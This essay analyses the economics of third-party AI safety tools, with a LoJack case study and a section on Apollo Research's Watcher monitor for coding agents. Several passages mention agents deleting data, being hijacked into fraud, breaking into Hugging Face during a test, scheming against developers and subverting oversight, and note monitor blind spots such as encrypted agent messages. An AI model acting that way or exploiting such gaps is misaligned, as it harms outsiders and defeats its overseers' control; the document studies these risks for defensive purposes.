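# Incentives for third-party safety tools built on AI platforms

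## Who pays for a safety tool and who benefits from it

Third-party safety tools are programs and services that monitor, restrict or test an AI system and are made by someone other than the company that trained the underlying model. They have a market because AI companies sell their models for others to build on. A retailer can run its help desk chatbot on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a software firm can hand part of its programming to an agent, a model that runs commands, edits files and browses the web by itself. This saves labour but creates risks. An agent may delete the wrong files, and a hostile customer may trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's address. Start-ups, university groups and volunteers write software to guard against such failures.

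Four parties have a stake in a third-party safety tool. The model developer trains the model and sells access to it. The deployed model or agent, with its interfaces and terms of use, is a platform on which others build. A deployer is a firm or person that uses the platform in its own work or product and may buy a safety tool for it. The tool maker builds the tool and is neither the model developer nor a deployer. Outsiders are other people the system affects, such as the owner of a website that an agent attacks or the recipient of a fraudulent message it sends.

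Safety tools come in a few common forms. A monitor watches what a model or agent does and flags or stops harmful actions. It might, for instance, stop a coding agent from copying a password file to an unknown server. A guardrail checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions against rules and blocks any that break them, such as a bank chatbot's reply that contains someone's card number. A testing tool searches for weaknesses before release, for instance by asking a chatbot thousands of trick questions and listing those that drew a forbidden answer. This is called red-teaming, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an exercise in which people or automated systems act as attackers.

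BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* groups opportunities for new companies by where their tools would be used. Model developers could use software for evaluating models and inspecting their internal workings. Start-ups that build applications could use content screening, red-teaming and monitoring for misuse. Large organisations that automate critical work could use run-time guardrails and tools that detect invented facts. Each tool has a plausible paying customer, but all of these customers build or use AI themselves.

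### Excludable goods, spillovers and hold-up

Whether anyone can make a living by selling a good depends largely on whether it is excludable and whether it is rival. A good is excludable if its seller can keep people who do not pay from using it, as the maker of a monitor can by requiring a licence key. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. A human red-teamer's time is rival, because hours spent working for one client are not available to another. Software is almost perfectly non-rival, since a second copy costs next to nothing.

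The two properties combine into four types of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) illustrates them with international examples, and each has a rough counterpart among safety tools.

| Type of good | Excludable? | Rival? | International example | Counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A cross-border oil reserve | A red-teamer's working week |
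| Club good | Yes | No | A satellite network | A monitor sold under licence |
| Common good | No | Yes | Ocean fish stocks | A free public test server that slows down when crowded |
| Public good | No | No | A stable climate | Fewer hijacked agents attacking strangers |

Public goods create a free-rider problem. Nobody can withhold the benefit from those who do not pay, so each beneficiary does best by waiting for someone else to pay. As a result, people usually supply less of the good than its total benefit to everyone would justify.

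A spillover is the part of a tool's benefit that goes to people who neither buy nor sell it. For example, when a monitor stops a hijacked agent from sending fraudulent emails, the people who would have received them benefit without paying. Economists have measured a similar spillover for LoJack, a car tracker. Capture is the share of a tool's total benefit that its maker turns into revenue, so a tool that does 100 dollars of good and earns its maker 20 dollars has a capture of 20 percent. A complement is a product that makes another more valuable. A monitor is a complement to an agent when having the monitor leads the owner to trust the agent with work that staff used to do.

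Hold-up occurs when one side makes an investment it cannot recover and the other side then changes the terms to take the gains. For example, a tool maker might spend a year fitting its monitor to one company's agent, and the company might then triple the price of the access the monitor needs. Model developers can face this risk too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that pays for safety training first and bargains over fees with its customers afterwards. In the model, the developer may invest too little because the fees do not repay it in full.

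### How far AI safety is a public good

The claim that AI safety is a public good predates the current market for safety tools. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, listed reducing existential risk, cutting carbon emissions and eradicating disease as global public goods that the world supplies only partly or not at all. It attributed this to the lack of a world government that can make countries contribute. Blomquist and colleagues add that a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but cannot capture all of its benefits, so markets may supply too little of it.

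Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from harms. Firms have weak reasons to prevent damage that is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to its source, and much of the potential damage from AI falls on third parties. Their example is a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the accounts of the company that made the system.

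The same problem is more severe for research. The paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls safety research "essentially a public good", with upfront costs and large spillovers. If a start-up pays to work out how to recognise a new kind of attack on agents, its rivals can copy the method, so the research benefits competing tool makers as well as the people the tools protect.

Blomquist and colleagues separate the outcome, a world in which AI systems do little harm, from the means of achieving it. The outcome is non-excludable, but the tools, standards and skilled people that bring it about may be excludable or rival. A guardrail behind a paywall is an ordinary commercial product even if some of its effects are public.

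A single party may also fund a public good alone if it gains enough to justify the full cost. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states, and suggest that a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own advantage and benefit others too, though they warn that powers acting alone may also contribute to a race. Similarly, a model developer that stands to lose a great deal of money from one bad incident may pay for a monitor by itself.

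Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that competing firms may make their models easier to control even if they don't care about safety, because controllable models write better code. They therefore ask regulators to specify the market failure before acting. This is a reasonable request, and the general claim that AI safety is a public good does not meet it. Regulators would need to work out who benefits from each tool and by how much.

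### Three groups of beneficiaries

Deployers gain by avoiding losses. A monitor that stops an agent from wiping a database saves the deployer the cost of restoring it, and a guardrail that catches leaked customer records may spare the deployer a fine and embarrassment. These gains are private and excludable, and a salesperson can estimate their monetary value.

The model developer gains in two ways. Deployers who have a good monitor will use the agent more and pay the developer for the extra usage. The developer also suffers fewer scandals, and the value of this second gain depends on how visible the harm is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism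 Forum, AI companies have seen much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security since the break-in. Hugging Face was an outsider, but the harm to it was public and easy to trace, so some of it came back to the developer as a business problem. A thousand small frauds by hijacked agents would motivate the developer less, because few of the victims would ever know which model was involved.

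Outsiders benefit when a safety tool prevents an AI agent from harming them. Nobody can charge them for this protection, because they would have to know that an agent was about to defraud them and that a particular tool stopped it.

Much AI safety software therefore offers a private benefit that sells well and a public benefit that hardly sells, often in the same program. Buyers pay for protection against data leaks because the data belong to them or their customers, but very few pay to protect strangers. Computer security has long had this problem. PC owners will pay for antivirus software that protects their own files, but will pay hardly anything to stop their machines from joining an attack on someone else's website.

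Some people in the field think the protection customers will pay for overlaps enough with what benefits everyone else that commercial demand could support much of the work on both. *The case for AGI safety products* makes this argument for tools against extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most human work. It is a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which was then changing from a fiscally sponsored project into a public benefit corporation. The post argues that many companies want to stop models from leaking private information and from falling to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A tool maker who solves these problems for many customers gains data and experience, some of which should carry over to rarer and more serious failures, such as an AI system that schemes against its own developer.

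The argument depends on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that dangerous future systems will resemble present ones, which the post's author calls "a very load-bearing assumption". The second is that customers will want the kind of monitoring that matters for extreme risks, which the author concedes nobody has yet verified in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor for coding agents costs $100,000 to build and run. It is worth $60,000 to deployers as a group, $30,000 to the model developer and $200,000 to outsiders. The total benefit is $290,000, which is $190,000 more than the cost, so the monitor is worth building.

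Sales to deployers bring in at most 60, and probably less, because no deployer will pay more than the tool is worth to it. Suppose there are two deployers, and the monitor is worth 45 to one and 15 to the other. At a price of 45 the tool maker sells one copy and earns 45, and at a price of 15 it sells two copies and earns 30. To collect the full 60, it would have to charge each deployer exactly what the monitor is worth to that deployer, which sellers seldom know, and it would still lose 40.

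The model developer could make up part of the loss. Under a perfect deal, it would hand over its entire benefit of 30, raising the tool maker's income to 90, still 10 short of the monitor's cost. No investor who wants the money back will fund the monitor, although its total benefits would be almost three times its cost.

Two separate gaps produce this result. One is in how the firms share their gains. The developer's 30 is money it receives whenever deployers use the monitor, whether or not it has contributed, and the tool maker will find it hard to prove how much extra usage the monitor caused.

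Hold-up makes sharing the cost even harder. If the monitor in the example instead cost 80 (60 to build and 20 to run), sales of 60 and the developer's contribution of 30 would cover it. But once the tool maker has spent the 60 on building, the developer can withdraw its contribution. The tool maker will keep running the monitor, because sales of 60 exceed the running cost of 20, but it will lose 20 overall. A tool maker who expects this will not build the monitor unless the developer's promise is binding.

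The other gap is the benefit that spills over to outsiders, and no contract between the firms can close it. If the outsiders' $200,000 is spread over 20,000 people, each gains $10. Fifty cents from each of them would cover the $10,000 still missing after a perfect deal between the firms. But outsiders are protected whether or not they pay, most will never learn that they needed the protection, and collecting 50 cents from a stranger costs more than 50 cents.

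A government or charity that pays on the outsiders' behalf has to cover only the missing sum, not the full 200. That sum is 10 if the firms have shared their gains perfectly, and 40 if the developer has contributed nothing. Lemley and Frischmann make the same point about inventions in general in *Spillovers*, arguing that society needs to give people some incentive to innovate but doesn't need inventors to collect the full benefit.

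With the three benefits fixed at 60, 30 and 200, the outcome depends on what the tool costs.

| Cost of the tool | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 60 | Sales to deployers can pay for it |
| From 60 to 90 | It needs a contribution from the model developer |
| From 90 to 290 | It is worth building, but the firms' combined gains do not cover the cost |
| Above 290 | It costs more than the good it does |

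### When sales alone are enough

If the monitor cost 40, a tool maker could sell it to the larger deployer at 45 and make a profit. The outsiders would also benefit without paying, but that would not justify a subsidy, because the monitor would exist without one.

Low capture is also normal. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that innovators in American business since the Second World War have kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations (*Who Gains from Innovation?*, National Bureau of Economic Research, 2004). In the worked example, sales of 60 out of a benefit of 290 give a capture of 21 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Nordhaus counts profit above the normal return and capture here counts revenue. Still, people kept inventing things even though nearly all of the value went to others, and whether a tool gets built depends on whether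 its revenue exceeds its cost.

People who invest in safety companies expect the private part of the benefit to be large. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston points to cybersecurity, which he puts at $300 billion, as the closest parallel. The Apollo post puts IT security at 5 to 10 percent of the IT market and calls a similar share plausible for AI safety, though it allows that the true figure could be much lower or higher. Both are arguments from analogy, and Ralston runs a fund that backs such companies. The size of the security industry also mostly reflects what firms will spend to protect themselves. Ralston accepts a limit of this kind, writing that the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival, are unlikely to be solved by profit alone.

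If a tool's private benefit covers its cost, a donor's money may achieve little. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues against charitable funding for safety work that AI companies would soon have done for commercial reasons, because the donor's money replaces the company's. By that reasoning, a charity should look for tools in the third row of the table and leave the first row to investors.

The spillover can still affect how widely deployers use an existing tool. At a price of 45, the smaller deployer, which values the monitor at 15, does not buy it. If half of the outsiders' benefit comes from monitoring that deployer's agents, outsiders lose 100 of benefit and the deployer loses 15, even though another copy would have cost almost nothing to supply. The tool maker has no incentive to prevent this loss. It also has little incentive to have its engineers work on catching harms to outsiders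 when its customers compare products on how well they catch leaks.

Wider use also has a downside, which a commenter on the Apollo post raised while considering whether to build monitors. If agents without monitors are too unreliable for commercial work, firms may deploy fewer of them, and a good monitor would then lead to more agents in use. A reply in the same thread, from someone whose team had decided to build monitors, judged the risk low and the benefits high because such tools are unlikely to push the frontier of AI capabilities. That addresses the worry about faster AI progress, but not the effect on an ordinary deployer's outsiders, who meet safer agents but also more of them. The 200 in the worked example therefore has to be a net figure. A monitor that mainly encouraged deployers to give their agents riskier jobs could sell very well while bringing that figure close to zero.

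## A measured spillover: the LoJack car tracker

The worked example used an invented figure of $200,000 for the benefit to outsiders. Economists have estimated the actual benefit to outsiders from LoJack, a car tracker that went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986. LoJack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal using receivers in patrol cars and helicopters. The company that sells LoJack does not make cars, so it is a third party, like a start-up that sells a monitor for another company's agent.

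Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated how much LoJack trackers benefited car owners who had not bought one. They found that buyers received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the total benefit of an additional tracker had historically been up to 15 times its cost.

### Why a hidden tracker protects other cars

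Buyers pay for a better chance of getting their car back. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the working paper, police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had LoJack and roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with the tracker and $4,000 without it. Thieves cannot see the tracker, so it does not make them less likely to steal the buyer's own car.

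LoJack puts no sticker on the car. A buyer who commented on Crooked Timber's *Lojack as a collective good* (2004) had asked a salesperson why, and was told that thieves who knew about the tracker would tear the car apart looking for it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, gives a similar reason: the company sells recovery, and a warned thief can make recovery harder. The secrecy therefore serves the paying customers, and other owners benefit by accident.

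Gonzalez-Navarro describes the thief's decision with an inequality. A thief steals a car when

B × (1 − P) − J × P ≥ C

B is what a chop shop (an illegal garage that resells stolen cars or strips them for parts) pays for the car. P is the chance that the police catch the thief before delivery, J is the thief's cost of going to jail, and C is the cost of carrying out the theft. If trackers are hidden, the thief must assume the same P for all cars that look alike.

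Suppose that B is $1,000 and J is equivalent to $10,000. The chance of capture is 5 percent for an ordinary car and 90 percent for a car with a tracker, and 2 percent of cars have one. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Situation | Chance of capture | Expected gain before the cost of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| No trackers | 5% | $450 |
| Hidden trackers in 2% of cars | 6.7% for every car | $263 |
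| The same trackers, marked with stickers | 90% for marked cars, 5% for the rest | A loss of $8,900 for marked cars, a gain of $450 for the rest |

A thief whose cost of stealing a car is $300 will steal cars in a city with no trackers and stop once 2 percent of cars have hidden ones. If stickers identify the cars with trackers, the thief avoids them and steals others.

Chop shops are more likely than individual thieves to receive a car with a tracker because they handle more cars. According to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, if 3 percent of cars have trackers, a shop that takes in 50 cars a year has a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one, and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95 percent chance. A single tracked car can lead the police to the whole business, and NBER reports that LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles.

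### What Ayres and Levitt found

According to the slides, the data cover 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. LoJack needs the cooperation of local police, so it entered one market at a time. South Florida followed Massachusetts in 1988, three more markets joined in 1990, and the total reached 12 by the end of 1994. Entry also took public money. *Electronic tracking system designed to help police curb car theft*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported before the Massachusetts launch that the governor was asking the legislature for $300,000 to equip 120 police cars. The gradual spread helped the researchers because in any given year some cities had the tracker and others did not.

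However, the company had not entered cities at random. Cities with LoJack had about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 12 across all the cities, so a simple comparison would have made the tracker look harmful. *Property Is Theft*, a Slate column about the study, explains that theft rates also affect the number of trackers, because people buy more security equipment where theft is common and regulators behave differently there. The column reports that a very large effect remained after Ayres and Levitt dealt with this problem.

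They also collected data on local economies, policing and the age of the population, since any of these could affect theft rates. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably with LoJack's presence, so a general fall in crime is less likely to explain the result.

Car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 percent in Newark and by almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Those falls include the effects of everything else that changed in these cities. The tracker itself prevents an estimated one theft a year for every three LoJacks installed in central cities, with a smaller effect in the rest of the state.

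This is a large effect, since only about 2 percent of cars carry a LoJack five years after it enters a market. In a city with a million people and 500,000 cars, that would be 10,000 trackers, which would prevent about 3,300 thefts a year. At the theft rate of the cities LoJack entered, the city would otherwise have 18,000 thefts a year, so the trackers would cut thefts by a little under a fifth.

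According to the Slate column, a LoJack costs about $100 a year and prevents about $1,500 in losses, which gives the 15-to-1 ratio. If a car has a 4 percent chance of being stolen in a year and the tracker reduces the average loss by $3,000, an owner without theft insurance saves $120 a year on average. That is 8 percent of the total benefit and just enough to justify buying the tracker. If the owner has insurance, most of the $120 goes to the insurer. The company captures about 7 percent of the benefit, a third of the figure for the monitor in the worked example.

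Insurers bear much of the cost of theft, so they had a reason to pay for some of this benefit. Some gave discounts to LoJack owners, but Ayres and Levitt found that the discounts were well below the socially optimal level. According to the Slate column, they were this low because an insurer that covers 10 percent of the population receives only 10 percent of the benefit, and because many states prohibited large discounts.

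The first reason is weaker than it looks. If insurers bore all the losses, an insurer with a tenth of the market would have gained $150 of the $1,500, enough to pay for the entire device in a high-crime city and still make money. An insurer with a twentieth of the market would have gained only $75, which would not have covered the device. Insurers may also have doubted that the device worked. Before the Massachusetts launch, a spokesman for the insurer Liberty Mutual would say only that he was "waiting to see".

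Ayres (2007), in *Freakonomics of car theft*, later questioned the study's assumption that a LoJack does not reduce the theft risk of the car it is in. He had spent a night with police in New Haven, Connecticut, tracking a stolen car to the home of the owner's cousin. The owner had bought the car used, didn't know it had a LoJack, and had arranged the theft for the insurance money. If owners who know about their tracker avoid such fraud, some of the measured fall in thefts is not a spillover to strangers. This can explain only a small part of the result, because to account for one fewer theft per three trackers, a third of all buyers would have to be planning a fake theft every year.

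### When thieves can tell which cars have protection

One worry was that LoJack would move crime without reducing it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Homing In on Hidden Transmitter*, a police officer studying the system for the city predicted that it would make thieves "go somewhere else". Ayres and Levitt checked whether thieves had moved to other cities or switched to crimes such as burglary. According to the Slate column, they concluded that LoJack mostly prevented crime.

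The column predicts the opposite effect from visible protection such as the Club, a steering-wheel lock, because a thief who sees the lock can take the next car. If total thefts stay the same, society has wasted the money it spent on locks. Widespread use of locks could still reduce theft by making it less profitable, so their effect on other owners could be good or bad.

In Mexico, LoJack itself became a visible form of protection because Ford's dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied an exclusive deal in which Ford fitted the tracker free to certain new models in four states. He used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 and compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, because comparing protected states with unprotected ones would have biased the result if thieves had moved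 from one to the other.

Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48 percent, which prevented about 119 thefts a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same Ford models rose by about 22 a year, so roughly 18 percent of the prevented thefts had moved there. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, which suggests that many thieves were supplying buyers who wanted parts for particular cars.

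The Mexican programme reduced theft by about 97 cars a year in total, but it harmed some owners outside it. The amount of displacement is uncertain, because Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft had concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to other states. Both versions conclude that the Mexican programme harmed other owners while the American one helped them, and both attribute the difference to whether thieves could tell which cars had the tracker.

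Displacement is less of a problem if every new car has protection. From 1998, the European Union required new cars to have electronic immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting without the right key. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the requirement cut the probability of car theft in the Netherlands by about 50 percent on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars.

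### Whether AI guardrails work in the same way

The 15-to-1 ratio comes from car theft in American cities and is not an estimate for AI guardrails. The way LoJack deters thieves could carry over, but only if attackers cannot tell which deployers are protected and if they lose something when caught.

Attackers can often find out whether a deployer has a guardrail. Someone who wants a shop's chatbot to reveal customer addresses can send it trick questions and see which ones it refuses. A monitor that alerts staff without blocking anything is harder to detect. Deployers also have reasons to advertise a good guardrail, since this reassures customers and may send attackers to a competitor. LoJack's maker, by contrast, kept its trackers hidden because this made stolen cars easier to recover.

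Hiding the protection would also achieve little if attackers lost nothing when they failed. In the car example, if J were zero, hidden trackers in 2 percent of cars would reduce the thief's expected gain only from $950 to $933. An attacker whose prompt is blocked usually loses a few seconds and tries again. To deter attackers as LoJack deters thieves, detection would have to make them lose something substantial, such as an account, their freedom or a method that took months to develop.

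Losing a method could set attackers back much as the break-up of a chop shop sets back car thieves. A tool maker that discovers a new attack on one customer can update its guardrail for all of them, and the method will soon stop working against them. The tool maker's other customers, who have paid for the tool, would benefit first. Deployers who don't use the tool would benefit only if the tool maker published what it had learned or the attacker gave up.

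Whether a blocked attack moves elsewhere depends on what limits the attacker. A car thief has time to steal only a few cars in a night, so a thief who avoids one car can take another. Similarly, a fraudster who works by hand and is blocked by one bank's help desk agent can switch to another bank, perhaps one that uses the same model, much as the Mexican thieves looked for the same Fords in other states. The fraudster doesn't have to travel, so more than 18 percent of blocked attacks might move. But if an attacker sends the same automated attack to every deployer at once, one deployer's guardrail does not change the number of attacks on the others.

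Accidents involve neither deterrence nor displacement, because nobody chooses the victim. If a monitor stops a coding agent from deleting the wrong folder, and the folder belongs to the deployer, there is no spillover. There is a spillover if the accident would have harmed an outsider, for instance by overloading a stranger's website with requests. For accidents like that, a car's brakes are a better comparison than LoJack, since they protect pedestrians directly.

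A monitor that blocks a hijacked agent's fraudulent emails also protects outsiders directly, and this protection grows roughly in proportion to use. If 2 percent of agents have a perfect monitor and all agents are equally risky, the monitor prevents about 2 percent of the harm. LoJack in 2 percent of cars would prevent nearly a fifth of thefts, because thieves also steal fewer cars without trackers.

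Measuring the spillover from a guardrail would require a tool that reached different groups of deployers at different times, and a count of harms that included people who had not bought it. Police and insurers record car thefts whether or not the car has a tracker, but harm from hijacked agents is harder to trace. Researchers would probably need attack records from model developers, which serve many deployers. If blocked attackers move on to unprotected deployers, attacks on that group will rise and comparing the two groups will overstate the guardrail's benefit, a problem that Gonzalez-Navarro avoided in Mexico.

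## Watcher: a monitor sold to users of Claude Code and Codex

Apollo Research, an AI safety group, makes Watcher, a monitor that runs alongside the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. It blocks actions such as leaking a password or deleting a shared database. Like LoJack's maker, Apollo sells protection to people who want it for themselves. But Apollo went into business to reduce extreme risks from AI, and reducing those risks would mostly benefit people who never buy Watcher.

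### From research group to software company

Apollo announced itself in 2023. It operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal matters for projects that lack charitable status, and donors paid for much of its early work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes one of the grants. The group specialised in testing whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

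In January 2026 the group moved its work into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. It named the investors in its first funding round, led by the venture firm 50Y, but not how much they invested. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at the value set by an outside firm.

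One of the three board seats belongs to a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Donors still fund part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research, including work that has no obvious buyer.

Luthien, another maker of AI safety tools, changed its legal form in the same way, but for more practical reasons. It had joined an accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies, and it found that grants came too slowly to keep up with the market.

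Apollo Research had a working prototype by the time it became a company. In *Apollo's product vision* (2026), it asked firms with large numbers of agent logs to become partners. In February, *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced Watcher and a partnership with Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway, Aperture, collects an entire organisation's agent traffic. Firms had to request early access. By August anyone could install Watcher for free (*Watcher is now self-serve*), and by early September Apollo had released a new version of Watcher Live, the part that blocks actions in real time.

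Watcher's free version sends an agent's actions to Apollo Research's cloud, where other AI models grade them for risk. Apollo's *Watcher*, a technical guide for teams, calls the product "free during alpha", so a price may follow. A firm can also run the system on its own servers and pay the model companies directly for the grading. Apollo sells an Enterprise version through individual calls, with no listed price. If Apollo pays for the grading in the free version, heavy users cost it money every working day, and it needs enough of them to start paying.

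### Depending on Anthropic and OpenAI

Watcher attaches to an agent through hooks, which are settings that make the agent call another program at certain moments, such as before running a command. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which hooks their agents offer, and Apollo's installer adds its own entries to the agents' settings files.

The platforms therefore control what Watcher can monitor. According to Apollo Research's *Supported agents*, Codex does not run Watcher's hooks until the user agrees to trust them, and it asks again whenever an update changes them. Codex also encrypts most messages between its agents so that only the model provider can read them. Watcher can record that an agent sent such a message but cannot check its contents. Watcher does not support Claude Tag, another Anthropic product, because Claude Tag does not run hooks that customers set up in a code repository.

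This exposes Apollo to hold-up, since a platform could narrow its hooks after Apollo had built a business on them, as happened to makers of safety tools for Twitter and Windows. Apollo has kept its platform-specific investment fairly small. Each new agent needs its own installer and hook package, but the rules and grading can be reused. By December 2026 Watcher also supported the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, and it could monitor several other agents through Tailscale's gateway without a Watcher program on each machine. If Apollo lost access to one platform, most of its engineering would still be usable, but it might lose its customers there.

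Apollo also depends on the two companies as suppliers. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a default set-up that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for a quick first check and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the final decision. Apollo estimates that this adds 3 to 5 percent to what a firm already spends on its agents. A firm that spends $1 million a year on agents would create $30,000 to $50,000 of extra model sales, much of it for the companies that sold it the agents. Part of the developer's gain therefore appears on an invoice, whereas the tool maker in the first worked example could not prove how much extra usage its monitor caused.

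This second dependence is easier to escape. Customers can choose other model providers, and Apollo's technical guide describes an earlier set-up that used Google's Gemini Flash for the first check. If one supplier raised its prices, Apollo could switch to another, whereas only Anthropic can provide hooks in Claude Code. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer their own action reviewers, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review. Apollo presents Watcher as a layer that lets a firm apply one set of rules to both agents.

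### What Apollo sells and what it gives away

Apollo's sales pitch for Watcher focuses on the buyer's own losses from data leaks, deleted code repositories and production outages. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) compares Watcher to device management and endpoint detection, two kinds of security software that large firms already buy. A security manager can fit such a product into an existing budget.

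Watcher grades each action from 1 to 10 by how far the user has lost control of the agent, with 10 meaning a possible catastrophe for the user's organisation. This gives outsiders some protection from runaway agents, since an agent that broke into a stranger's server on its own initiative should still score highly. It protects them less from a customer who wants the harm done. Apollo treats the user's authorisation as the most important early judgement in grading an action, so the grade gives little basis for stopping an agent that sends misleading emails on its owner's orders.

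Watcher does more than customers usually request. A recruitment post, *apollo research is hiring across watcher product engineering*, describes it as one of the few products that address deception and the subversion of oversight as well as ordinary security problems. The case for AGI safety products, by Apollo's chief executive, depends on customers wanting this kind of monitoring. Bundling this monitoring with leak protection gets it into use, but sales of the bundle will not show whether customers would pay for it separately.

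Apollo also gives away research. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists a comparison of 16 language models as judges of coding agents and a study of how to write instructions for a monitor. The Watcher Live announcement includes the full grading scale, with examples for each score. Apollo says it publishes its findings partly to help AI companies improve their own monitoring. It has also tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's built-in reviewers for weaknesses. After a pilot with Anthropic, it tested Codex's auto-review in September 2026 and began working with OpenAI to fix the problems it found. Those fixes may also benefit people who don't use Watcher.

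Rival tool makers benefit too. They can copy the grading scale for free, though reproducing the labelled test data behind it would cost more. Publishing may also help Apollo recruit researchers and win customers.

### Would a firm buy it?

Apollo reports that, in its own tests, Watcher Live catches 93 percent of high-severity failures (those scoring 8 or more) and blocks no harmless actions. To measure the catch rate, Apollo inserted failures of chosen severity into recorded coding sessions, which gave it 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. It chose the models and blocking thresholds that did best on its evaluations, so the 93 percent may be somewhat high. The cost figure comes from 7,500 actions in Apollo's recent coding sessions, and costs may differ for firms whose agents do different work.

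Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on coding agents, and running Watcher would add 4 percent, or $40,000, before any licence fee. Without a monitor, its agents would cause an expected $70,000 of serious harm a year, half to the firm and half to outsiders. The harm figures are invented, and the example assumes that catching 93 percent of failures prevents 93 percent of the harm.

The monitor would save the firm 0.93 × $35,000 = $32,550 of its own losses, which is $7,450 less than the monitor costs to run, so the firm does not buy it. It would save the firm and the outsiders together 0.93 × $70,000 = $65,100, which is $25,100 more than it costs, so it is worth running when everyone's losses are counted.

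A better monitor would not solve this problem, because even one that caught every failure would save the firm only $35,000. At the current monitor's cost and catch rate, buying it would make sense only if the firm bore at least 61 percent of the harm. For society as a whole, the monitor would be worth running even if it caught only 58 percent of failures.

The result is sensitive to the running cost. Apollo offers a cheaper configuration, Lite, which it reports catches 88.4 percent of high-severity failures and adds 1 to 3 percent to agent costs. The table uses the same invented losses and again leaves out the licence.

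| Configuration | Running cost | Firm's gain after cost | Everyone's gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default at 3% | $30,000 | $2,550 | $35,100 |
| Default at 4% | $40,000 | −$7,450 | $25,100 |
| Default at 5% | $50,000 | −$17,450 | $15,100 |
| Lite at 2% | $20,000 | $10,940 | $41,880 |

In this example, Lite is the best choice for the firm and for everyone together, unless its longer delays take up a lot of the firm's programmers' time. The availability of Lite weakens the case for a subsidy, because the firm would buy it without one as long as the licence cost less than about $10,900.

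At higher levels of expected harm, the spillover also affects which monitor a firm buys. Moving from Lite at 2 percent to the default at 4 percent costs another $20,000 and prevents about 4.5 percent more of the harm. Counting the harm to everyone, the upgrade is worthwhile once expected harm exceeds roughly $440,000 a year. A firm that bears half of the harm would not upgrade until the total reached about $880,000. Between those two figures, it would buy Lite even though the default would be better overall.

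The firm is more likely to buy than this arithmetic implies, for two reasons. An expected loss of $35,000 a year might be a 1 percent chance of losing $3.5 million, and a firm that could not survive such a loss may pay more than $35,000 a year to avoid it. The arithmetic also leaves out the monitor's value as a complement to the agents. But the firm has to estimate the chance of a loss, which it has probably never measured, and it may guess too low.

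### Buyers cannot tell a good monitor from a poor one

The calculation assumed that the firm knew and believed the 93 percent figure. Apollo concedes that the cost of any particular bad action is complicated to quantify, which makes it hard for security buyers to judge what a monitor is worth. It says it is working on better estimates.

Buyers also learn little from experience. Suppose a firm's agents would cause two serious failures a year. A monitor that catches 93 percent of such failures has an 86 percent chance of catching both, while one that catches 70 percent has a 49 percent chance. About half the firms that bought the poorer monitor would therefore see no misses in a year. Firms would also fail to notice some misses, such as a leaked password.

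In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose a careful monitor is worth $50,000 a year to a buyer and costs its maker $40,000 to supply, while a careless one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If half the monitors on sale are careful and buyers cannot tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $35,000. The makers of careful monitors would lose $5,000 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only careless monitors remain and pay no more than $20,000. The market loses the $10,000 of value that each sale of a careful monitor would have created.

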